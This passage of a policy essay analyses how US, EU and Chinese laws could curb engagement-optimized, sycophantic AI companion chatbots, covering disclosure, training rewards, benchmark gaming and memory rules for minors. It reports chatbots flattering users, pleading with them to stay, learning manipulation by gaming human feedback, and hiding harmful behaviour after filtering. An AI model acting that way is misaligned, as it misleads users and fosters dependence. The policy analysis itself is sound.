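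This example assumes that the starting model gives the two replies equally often and that β, which sets how hard training pushes toward high scores, is 2. Juniper would then encourage the user to stay home in 84% of its replies if trained on the devoted users' choices, and in 16% if trained on the counselors'. Either version could pass a sycophancy test of factual questions, and the maker could truthfully publish the same disclosure for both.

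The disclosure also omits β, which sets how hard Juniper is trained toward the reviewers' preferences. If β were 1, Juniper would reproduce the reviewers' rate of 70% or 30%, but the harder training exaggerates whatever the majority preferred.

To tell these two versions apart, a reader would need to know who the reviewers were or, better, see how the reward model scored a fixed set of prompts like this one. Those scores reflect the combined effect of the reviewers, their instructions and the conversations they judged, so the maker would not have to describe each in detail. But the scores cover only the situations in the prompts, and someone independent would have to check that the maker reported them honestly.

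### Trade secrets, gaming and unread notices

Developers may object that weights and rater guidelines are trade secrets. Guidelines in particular can take years to develop, and a competitor could copy them quickly. The AI Act addresses this by requiring authorities to keep what they receive confidential. A disclosure law could require companies to publish the signals, the question put to raters and the launch metrics, and to give the weights and full guidelines only to regulators. Some companies have already published such material voluntarily. Meta's researchers, for example, gave the exact weights in their Love experiment.

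People might also exploit the disclosed information. Reviglio and Fabbri mention this risk for feeds, where a malicious creator who knows the ranking criteria can design posts to suit them. Creators don't compete for the top position in a chatbot's replies, but a group of users could coordinate their ratings to influence training.

The developer has more opportunity to game the rule. It could train the reward model to do well on the published test prompts, which is a reason for a regulator to keep some prompts secret. It could also replace retention as a signal with something that predicts retention. A list of signals would not expose this, but an explanation of why the developer chose them might. Article 27's requirement to give reasons fits poorly with weights that software has learned, but it is worth keeping for chatbots because people choose which signals to reward.

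Another problem is that hardly anyone will read the disclosure. ITIF calls warning labels and disclosures "mostly ineffective", and the evidence on terms and conditions supports this for ordinary users. But *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee platforms. A regulator or journalist needs to read the statement only once to compare it with the company's behavior. This is a good reason to write the disclosure for experts and publish it outside the terms and conditions. The argument is weaker for the AI Act's version because journalists and outside researchers never see it.

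None of these replies shows that disclosure would change the objective. Budzinski and Karg (2022), in *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, wrote that the DSA's transparency rules might remain "a paper tiger" because they do not prevent the distortions they reveal. A company could disclose that it trains its companion for retention and keep doing so. Disclosure would mainly help someone who can act on it, such as a regulator or a parent choosing an app.

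### "You are talking to an AI"

American states have concentrated on a much simpler disclosure, that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users this if a reasonable person could be misled. New York's 2025 law requires a similar notice at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system.

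These notices are easy to understand, and a regulator can check compliance by opening the app. They address deception about what the user is talking to, a real concern with companions that claim to have feelings or a life of their own. But both versions of Juniper would display the same notice, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest it would do little to weaken the influence of either version.

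SB 243 also requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to ITIF, the report must include how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and its protocols for when users express suicidal thoughts. That gives the state data about a serious risk, but an operator could submit a complete report without revealing that it trains its chatbot to keep distressed people talking.

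A legislature could require operators to add a sentence to the existing notice that says whether they train the chatbot on users' ratings, conversation length or return visits. The sentence would be short enough for users to read, and it would put the operator's answer on record.

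## Limits on engagement optimization and sycophancy

When disclosure is not enough, a legislature can set limits at four points: the data a developer trains on, the reward it trains toward, the features of the product, and the replies users read. Feed laws offer little guidance on the reward, because legislators deliberately left the objective out of the best-known American ones.

### How feed laws define an addictive feed

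New York's SAFE for Kids Act defines a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or the user's device. California's SB 976, also from 2024, uses almost the same definition. Both exempt posts the user asks to see, including those from accounts the user follows, so a platform can still show a teenager the newest posts from friends. Neither definition mentions engagement or requires proof that anyone is addicted.

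This makes the laws easier to enforce. Investigators can test whether a feed uses personal data by opening two accounts that follow the same people, lingering on dieting videos with one, and comparing what each account is shown next. If the feeds diverge, the platform is probably responding to the accounts' behavior. Proving that a feed maximizes engagement would be harder, because investigators would need its ranking weights, and the company could reply that it uses watch time only as evidence of what people enjoy.

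The definition only roughly captures what worried legislators. A feed would count as addictive if it ranked posts by what each teenager had called worthwhile in surveys, but not if it showed every teenager the same hundred most compulsively watched videos.

The proxy fails altogether for chatbots. A chatbot has to use what the user has just typed, so a ban on using information about the user would make conversation impossible. The ratings that trained it to flatter may have come from other people, months earlier. A child who opens a new account still gets replies shaped by those ratings. Two test accounts would receive equally flattering answers, so comparing them would not reveal the flattery.

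### Europe's cases against addictive design

The European Commission has relied on the DSA's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the program within days and that August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

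In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's main app also breached the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, and for offering screen-time tools that were easy to dismiss. This approach can affect the objective, because the Commission suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender system itself. But most standalone chatbots are largely outside the DSA.

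The DFA would apply regardless of the type of service. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid any business from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The proposal has separate rules on addictive design. Breaking any of its digital fairness rules would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

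Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) of the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", a term that consumer law applies to choices such as whether to buy something. A companion that kept someone talking by pretending to be hurt could therefore distort a transactional decision even if the user never paid. It is less clear that a companion's reply is part of an "online interface". The DSA defines that term as any software, which would include a chatbot, but a company could argue that Article 10 is about buttons and menus rather than conversation.

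### Training data

The table shows where the main chatbot clauses act and what a regulator would have to examine to enforce them.

| Point | Clauses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adam's Law on children's personal information; S9051B on destroying algorithms; China's consent rule | Records of what entered training |
| Reward | China's rule on service goals, in part | Reward models, weights and internal targets |
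| Product feature | China's two-hour reminder and exit rule; the ban on unpredictable rewards, dropped from SB 243 | The app in use |
| Output | S9051B on flattery and engagement; Adam's Law on praise and breaks; Article 5 of the EU AI Act on manipulation | Conversations and, for Article 5, their effects |

From July 2027, Adam's Law will allow operators to use personal information they gather from children through a chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law. The clause, as GovBuddy reproduces it, does not mention training, so whether it bars training on children's chats depends mainly on how courts read "necessary" and "maintain".

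A child who asks for help with an essay is requesting a reply, and the company can provide one without training on the conversation. The company could plausibly argue that it needs to train on chats in which the chatbot got something wrong in order to maintain it. That argument is weak for training on hearts or return visits, because a chatbot doesn't have to become more likable to keep working.

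Even under the strict reading, an operator could get around the clause. Adam's Law takes its definition of personal information from California's privacy law, which excludes deidentified data, so the operator could remove whatever links the chats to a child and then train on them. It could also train on adults' ratings and offer the resulting chatbot to children. Only public prosecutors could bring a case, because the right of children and parents to sue does not cover the data rules.

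China's measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, directly regulate model training. Providers need a user's separate consent to train on conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation of the measures. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect that companies that train on chats unless the user opts out may have to change this practice.

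The December 2025 draft was broader. It would have required separate consent for training on any log of emotional interaction, according to *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026). The final rule probably protects a confession about depression but not a heart reaction to a joke. Heart reactions are the kind of data that Han and colleagues used to train Meta's chatbot for approval.

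S9051B's remedy, destroying algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, applies only after they have been trained. The Federal Trade Commission obtained a similar order in 2022 against the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

The New York State Senate's bill text lists destruction as one way to strip a company of its gains from a violation. This gives the attorney general an argument that goes beyond unlawful data collection. If a chatbot unlawfully flattered minors and they gave it a thumbs up, those ratings are arguably gains from the violation, and so is a reward model trained on them. A court might refuse to make a company destroy a general assistant over a tiny share of its training data. Ordering the company to delete the reward model and retrain without the ratings would be more proportionate, though no court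 has yet considered the argument.

Data rules have little effect on a company that relies on paid annotators instead of its users' reactions, as Meta did for its AI characters.

### The reward

None of these laws specifies which signals a developer may reward. Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features and system behaviors that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh notes that training and reinforcement can produce such behavior, yet Article 14 does not expressly address training, which creates a potential gap. A provider would have to retrain its model if nothing else stopped the behavior, but if filtering replies were enough, it could keep the training reward that produced the behavior.

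China's Article 10 comes closest to a limit on the objective. It prohibits providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. A company that set its product team a target for emotional dependence would clearly break this rule, but few companies would describe their targets that way. A company in China could make engagement its goal, as Meta did for its AI characters, and say, and sincerely believe, that engaged users are satisfied users.

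Chinese regulators would also have trouble discovering what a developer rewards. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover training data, hours of use and users' ages, among other things, but it doesn't have to cover the reward. Fines are low. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they reach about $15,000 in serious cases and $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also shut a service down, which is a much greater threat.

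Regulating the reward requires care because a complete ban on training with user feedback would also deprive developers of information about wrong answers and needless refusals. A narrower rule could let developers train on reports of errors but not on hearts or return visits. Enforcing that rule would require access to the training process, whereas anyone with an account can read a chatbot's replies.

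### Product features

*SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators considering the bill in July 2025, attributes sycophancy to reinforcement learning that favors pleasant short-term interactions over long-term well-being. But the bill restricted the rewards a chatbot gives its users, not the rewards a developer uses in training.

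The bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Slot machines use irregular payouts to keep people playing. The committee's example for chatbots was an unsolicited "I miss you" to someone who had stopped using the app. The clause also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The legislature removed the entire clause before passing the bill.

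The clause would have been useful against gimmicks such as Linky's slot-machine games. In conversation, however, a reward is hard to define. A good joke pleases the user at an unpredictable moment, and a tutor's follow-up question encourages a response. Adam's Law is more specific. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or soliciting gifts or purchases by presenting them as necessary to maintain the relationship.

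China requires AI companions to show a time reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Sofi, writing about the draft, observes that this is simple to build because it needs only a timer, and argues that it attacks the companies' main way of making money, which is to maximize session length and dependence. That seems too strong, because a reminder interrupts a session without changing what the developer trains the chatbot to do, and users can ignore it, just as they can dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes four times a day may never see one.

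China's rule on ending conversations may be more useful. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. An inspector could test compliance by saying goodbye a hundred times and counting the replies that plead with the user to stay or change the subject.

### What chatbots may say

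New York's S9051B prohibits features that generate outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" if the user is a minor or the operator has not checked the user's age. It does not define flattery or sycophancy. California's Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" when a chatbot talks to a child.

New York's clause is stricter and broader than California's. A California operator can defend itself by showing it took sensible precautions, even if the chatbot sometimes flattered users. S9051B has no such defense and applies to features that generate flattery "at any point" in an interaction. An operator might still argue that an isolated compliment is not a "design feature", the term the law uses.

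The word "sycophancy" also covers agreement without praise. Suppose a 15-year-old describes a quarrel and the chatbot replies, in a flat tone, that the other person was entirely to blame. The reply contains no praise, so California's clause probably doesn't apply, but New York's might. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the broader wording, because endorsement changed people's judgments whether or not the chatbot sounded warm.

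China prohibits excessively catering to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The reason, 段 and colleagues explain, is that a companion that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of one another and weaken their social skills. But a regulator may have to prove damage to relationships as well as flattery. This could be difficult except in extreme cases, since Kirk and colleagues found no measurable effect on social health after a month of short daily conversations with a warm chatbot.

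Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets an even higher bar. Under its ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
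- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique, but it still requires distorted behavior and significant harm.

The word "purposefully" appears to exclude a developer that rewarded approval and accidentally produced a manipulative chatbot. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices read the ban more broadly, recognizing that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback during training. The requirement of significant harm is the greater obstacle. A chatbot that encouraged a recovering addict to take drugs, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, could meet it, but one that made users slightly less willing to apologize probably wouldn't. Article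 10 of the DFA has no such requirement, so its ban would be easier to apply to everyday manipulation.

### New York's engagement clause

S9051B also prohibits outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The Business Council calls this clause "vague and circular" in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo against an earlier version of the bill. The Council says nobody can tell optimizing engagement from giving a helpful, responsive answer.

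Circularity is the more serious charge, because the clause protects the chatbot's own guardrails, which the operator usually chooses. An operator with strict guardrails can therefore violate it more easily than one with hardly any. The wording also misdescribes how chatbots work, because a single reply doesn't optimize anything. Developers optimize for engagement during training and when they choose which version to release.

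One possible reply is that the clause applies only when engagement conflicts with a guardrail. Suppose a chatbot's rules require it to drop a role-play and offer a crisis line when a user mentions suicide, but it stays in character and keeps the user talking. A court could see both the guardrail and the departure from it in the transcript, and would not need a theory of engagement. New York's 2025 companion law already requires operators of AI companions to have a suicide protocol, so at least these operators cannot avoid the clause by having no guardrails. The attorney general can also issue rules that make the terms more precise. Consumer law has long relied on broad words like "unfair", which regulators and courts have defined case by case.

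These replies defend the clause by reading it narrowly. It would penalize a company whose chatbot breaks safety rules to keep someone talking, and other parts of S9051B already prohibit promoting suicide or discouraging a user from seeking help. Engagement optimization that broke no safety rule would remain legal. The Business Council also fairly objects that a company acting in good faith could face penalties without first getting a chance to fix the problem, and the final bill text still contains no such grace period.

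### Three hard cases

The Business Council's own example is an AI tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." If the answer was good, California's law should allow the praise because it is proportionate. In New York, unless the tutor is exempt, the words "I think" could make the sentence a prohibited "personal opinion" even if the praise is deserved. The tutor could avoid the problem by saying that the answer is correct and that the student showed every step. This may be better teaching, but there is little reason for a law aimed at companions to require it. If the answer was wrong, the same praise would plausibly violate the rules in New York, and also in California if it was excessive.

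Neither state prohibits a developer from training a chatbot with thumbs-up ratings as its only reward. California's data rule might prevent the developer from using children's ratings, but adults' ratings would produce much the same chatbot. The developer would violate S9051B only once the chatbot flattered a minor or a user of unknown age. The engagement clause might not apply, because training for approval does not necessarily prolong conversations, as Meta's experiment with Love reactions showed.

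The hardest case is a model that a company releases because it raised retention in an A/B test. Choosing among versions this way can make chatbots more flattering even if their training uses no user data and their reward includes no engagement signal. Suppose a company builds eight versions whose flattery and retention vary at random, with a correlation of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the version with the best retention will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on retention and therefore 0.5 × 1.42 = 0.71 above it on flattery. After five rounds, with each new set of eight varying just as much around the last winner, flattery will have risen by about 3.6 standard deviations on average.

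None of the American clauses limits this kind of selection. S9051B would apply only to the resulting flattering replies, and only for the users it protects. China's rule on service goals would apply if the company were seeking dependence, but the company would say it was seeking a product people come back to.

### Measuring sycophancy

To enforce a ban on sycophancy, a regulator needs a way to measure it. One common method is to challenge a chatbot's answer and see whether it gives in. SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025) did this with math and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases across three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But in 44% of all cases, the challenge led the model to replace a wrong answer with a right one, and in only 15% did the model end up accepting a wrong answer. A company could therefore report 58% or 15% from the same test, depending on whether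 it counted changes to right answers.

BrokenMath, also from 2025, contains competition problems that researchers altered to make them false. It tests whether a model detects the error or produces a "proof" anyway. GPT-5 did best among the models tested but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time.

These tests need questions with known answers, and questions about a friend or a job rarely have them. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for advice, avoids this problem by describing the same moral conflict to a model from each side. A model that supports both parties is following the user, even if nobody knows who was right. The models agreed with whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

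Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so these scores are more useful for comparing the tests than for judging today's chatbots. Results from real conversations are more relevant to enforcement. But a regulator that relied on an average would miss the problem in subjects such as spirituality, where Anthropic found far more sycophancy than in personal guidance overall.

A company can also improve its score without removing the incentive to flatter. The simplest way is to instruct the model to be candid, as OpenAI did overnight with GPT-4o, or to filter out replies that a classifier flags as sycophantic. The company could also penalize flattery only on the kinds of questions in the test.

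The earlier example of a flawed business plan shows how well this can work. With a weight of 2 on thumbs up and β at 5, the chatbot flattered the user 82% of the time, because the flattering reply scored 0.3 points higher than the candid one. Suppose the replies to a factual question have the same scores, and the developer subtracts 1 point from any reply that endorses a factual error. The flattering reply now scores 0.7 points lower, and its share drops to 1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.7)), or 3%. A benchmark of factual questions would show almost no sycophancy. People who asked about their business plans would still get flattery 82% of the time, because the weight on thumbs up has not changed.

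The reward used in training matters even though users see only the replies, because tests of those replies don't cover every kind of conversation. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, filtering the training data only replaced one harmful behavior with another that was harder to detect. If the reward stays the same, training may produce a form of pleasing the user that the test doesn't measure.

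### When Chinese services withdrew their companions

Around the time China's measures took effect, several large companies removed companions instead of redesigning them. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao retired its custom characters on 30 June, and that Alibaba's Qianwen and ByteDance's Doubao shut theirs down by 15 July. Doubao let users view and save their chat histories for another three months, while the other two advised users to save everything beforehand. The dedicated companion apps Maoxiang and Xingye kept operating with new restrictions.

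The measures prohibit virtual partners and relatives only for minors, so companies did not have to remove these characters for adults. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the shutdowns as compliance with the new rules, but Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing alone does not prove this. One plausible explanation is that companions were a minor feature of these general assistants, and removing them was safer than guessing how much warmth counted as "excessive catering". Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users by June 2026 according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), could easily do without its characters, whereas Maoxiang's business depends on them.

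Many users were devastated. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, told the Associated Press that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users complained to the companies and the authorities, uninstalled the apps in protest, or uploaded their chat histories to other services, hoping to revive their companions.

Yuan and colleagues analyzed 89 posts on the social network RedNote about the changes, along with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users shared instructions for saving chats, moved their characters to other apps, and rebuilt them with models on their own computers. But a saved history often didn't restore the relationship. One person who had talked to a companion for almost three years doubted that a copy with the same memories and character would be the same companion. Some users blamed the regulation,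 while others argued that the companies had made a commercial choice, because other apps were still running.

These accounts come from people upset enough to post, so they do not show how most users reacted. Some also support the regulators' concern. A woman named Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modeled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her use had become an addiction that made her cling to the past. When Doubao withdrew the character, she joined a group that campaigned for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang, and paid for a replacement on another platform. She still wanted the original companion and said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

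Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, argues that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters elsewhere. The measures already require notice before a service closes and an option to copy chat histories. But Yuan and colleagues point out that the measures set no minimum notice period and no common format that would let another service use the copied data.

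## Switching off personalization and memory

A law can also leave a company's objective alone and let users opt out of personalization. The EU did this for feeds in Article 38 of the DSA, and legislators are applying a similar idea by restricting what chatbots remember about minors. When a user turns off personalization in a feed, some other order replaces the ranking by predicted engagement, whereas turning off a chatbot's memory removes information about the user but doesn't change the trained model.

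### Article 38 and Meta's hidden feed

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. This version can be chronological, but a list of the most popular videos in the country would also qualify. *The EU Digital Services Act* interprets the article as covering advertisements too, so users should be able to turn off ads based on profiling.

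Article 38 does not make the non-profiled option the default. Article 27 requires only that users can choose between the available options at any time, through a directly and easily accessible control.

Public figures on how many people use these options are hard to find, and the Commission does not seem to have them either. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often users switch to a non-profiled system or change other settings (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Low use would be hard to interpret because at least one company made the option difficult to find and keep selected.

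Meta hid the non-profiled feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels association of digital rights groups, describes this in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. Facebook and Instagram also returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened the app or moved between its sections. In April 2025, the German civil rights group GFF (2025) and three other organizations complained to regulators that Meta prevented people from making the non-profiled feed their default.

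One of those organizations, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, then sued. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach. The court found that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy. Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them for most users in about three months, on 6 January 2026.

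The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagrees and plans to contest it in full proceedings. The court did not rule on the features that users lost, because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on them. The changes apply only in the Netherlands. Fabbri reports that Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

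Meta's own auditors, however, had inspected Facebook and reported that the control was "directly and easily accessible", according to Solarova and colleagues, who object that such audits overlook whether people understand the controls or notice any change. YouTube also faces a complaint, from EDRi (2026), that its non-profiled option is counterintuitive and difficult to access.

### What changes without personalization

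Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, give some idea of what people would gain by switching. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned active users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect.

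The accounts people followed help explain this difference. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off therefore did not undo its earlier effects.

Neither switch affected how strongly people identified with a party or disliked the other side. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* analyzes the debate as a whole and reports that the chronological feed reduced political segregation. People engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly among the leaders they already followed. The analysis assumes that users of the chronological feed see only leaders they have retweeted before, so it simplifies real use.

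A chronological feed is better in some respects and worse in others. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared a week of each timeline and found that the algorithm showed people less news, but of higher quality. People's attitudes toward the platform and their information changed less than their behavior did. Milli and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage of the algorithm. Its tweets made users feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than the newest tweets did, and 0.08 standard deviations better about their own side.

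Another experiment kept the algorithm but changed what it favored. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that showing X users more or less partisan hostility changed their feelings about the other party. Users shown less hostility opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group, but neither this difference nor the change in time spent on X was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a platform can sometimes change its objective without losing much use.

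Regulators can learn from this that the default can matter more than whether an alternative exists. Someone who starts with the profiled feed may follow accounts that continue to shape what they see in the non-profiled one, and if their choice to switch expires each session, they keep returning to the default. A chatbot could create the same problem, because someone who turns off its memory after a year may already be attached to the chatbot, and the company may still have everything it stored.

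### How a chatbot remembers

Article 38 will soon apply to part of ChatGPT. The European Commission finished assessing ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 and designated it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it is unclear whether ordinary chat will ever be covered in its own right.

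It is also unclear what would count as an answer without profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that using memory from earlier sessions to shape answers should count as profiling. Letting users turn memory off and open a temporary chat could then satisfy Article 38. But within a single session, a person may still reveal an illness, a job or a political opinion, which the chatbot will use in later answers.

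Persistent memory is a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. The model itself doesn't change while someone talks to it. It produces each reply from the text it receives at that moment, usually the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Memory is additional software that saves information from one conversation and supplies it in another. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

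1. The software saves transcripts, short notes or both. A language model often writes the notes, such as "Maya is 15, has a chemistry exam on Friday and feels left out by her friends."
2. When Maya sends a new message, the software looks for relevant material. It may load a short profile every time. To search a larger archive, it can turn each saved passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the new message, and pick the passages whose numbers are most similar. A message about not being able to sleep could bring up the exam even if Maya doesn't mention it.
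3. The software adds this material to the text the model receives, and the model writes a reply that takes it into account. It might ask whether Maya is worried about chemistry.
4. The software may then update the notes, so that the next conversation starts with a fuller picture of her.

A memory switch can stop any of these steps. If it stops only the second and third, Maya's notes stay on the company's servers and can be used again when someone turns memory back on. Neither the steps nor the switch changes the numbers that training set inside the model.

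### Three memory rules for minors

Adults can generally choose whether a chatbot keeps a memory of them. New York and California have enacted restrictions for minors, and the European Commission has proposed one.

| | New York's S9051B | California's Adam's Law | EU KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | Not yet law |
| What the operator may not use | Health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Earlier conversations, while memory is off | Information or analysis from earlier interactions |
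| Can a parent allow it? | No | Yes, through a linked account | The restriction applies by default |
| Exception for safety | None | Yes | Yes |

The New York State Senate's bill text bars operators from using such information if they acquired it more than twelve hours ago "or in any previous user session". If Maya mentions her friends, closes the app and returns ten minutes later, the chatbot can't use what she said. The twelve-hour limit matters only when a session lasts longer than that. The bill does not define a session, so without this limit an operator could treat a conversation that continues for months as a single session and keep using the information.

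The New York rule restricts the use of information, not its storage, and it covers only certain subjects. A chatbot could probably remember that a student prefers Python, but "matters personal to the user" could include almost anything about that student's life.

California's law is broader but has more exceptions. The text reproduced by GovBuddy defines persistent memory as using any prior conversations in future ones. It must be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The definition excludes information the chatbot needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. A tutor could therefore remember a student's grade level with memory off, but a companion's developer might also try to describe a preference for late-night emotional conversations as a setting.

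The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can reopen a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. Because the law states this exception only for that age group, a 15-year-old may need a parent's permission to continue yesterday's homework chat. The law also appears to let operators turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if effective safeguards keep it from weakening other protections. One such safeguard would stop the chatbot from using memory to continue earlier conversations on topics the operator considers especially risky.

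The proposed EU rule covers analysis as well as information, so a provider that deleted Maya's transcripts but kept a note that she responds well to reassurance would still be reusing her earlier interactions. Read literally, it might also cover a reward model trained on her ratings. That reading seems unlikely, because the proposal's explanation, as Roeingh summarizes it, is about memory that accumulates sensitive information and reinforces harmful patterns over time.

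### Why the model still flatters

The example of the flawed business plan shows what a memory switch can and cannot do. With a weight of 2 on thumbs up, the chatbot flattered the user 82% of the time without any memory. Suppose it now has a note that the user gets upset by criticism, which raises the chance of a thumbs up for flattery from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowers it for candor from 0.55 to 0.45. For another user, the note says that they want blunt criticism, and the chances are 0.5 for flattery and 0.8 for candor. If the chatbot learned during training to use such notes, it would flatter users this often:

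| What the chatbot remembers | Trained with a weight of 2 on thumbs up | Trained without thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because memory is off | 82% | 18% |
| The user gets upset by criticism | 97% | 18% |
| The user wants blunt criticism | 1% | 18% |

In an example with invented percentages, turning off memory reduces flattery of the sensitive user from 97% to 82%, while removing thumbs up from the reward reduces it to 18%. The user who asked for blunt criticism is worse off without memory, because the chatbot returns to the reply that most people reward. California's exception for preferences could preserve such a request. In practice, a note could also change which reply is best, but the example shows why a memory rule can't replace a rule about training.

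Memory also made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot singled out users based on clues in the current conversation, which it would still have under a ban on using earlier information. OpenAI suspected that memory contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, and if it did, restricting memory could still help somewhat.

Memory may matter more over time than in a single reply. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and encourages them to come back. No single message looks harmful, but the child may come to rely on the chatbot over weeks or months. Restricting memory makes this continuity harder to create and protects the child's privacy, but it doesn't prevent the companion from offering the same affection to everyone who opens the app.

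### When forgetting is dangerous

Roeingh also gives the strongest argument against a complete ban. In a hypothetical example, a child tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. If the chatbot has no record of that conversation, it may treat a question about painkillers, or a cheerful goodbye, as ordinary. Clinicians ask about earlier suicidal thoughts to avoid the same mistake.

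The KIDS Act addresses this by allowing providers to reuse earlier information when safety requires it. Adam's Law does something similar by excluding information needed for the child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. It also requires operators to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it if they have alerted a parent to an imminent threat or know that the conversations caused the child's death or serious harm. But the chatbot won't necessarily use these records the next day.

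New York's bill has no safety exception. It specifically restricts information about mental health and well-being, so it would prevent the chatbot from using the disclosure the next morning. The operator would have to rely on signs in the new conversation. A court might strike down an attorney general's rule that allowed what the statute prohibits, so an amendment would be safer.

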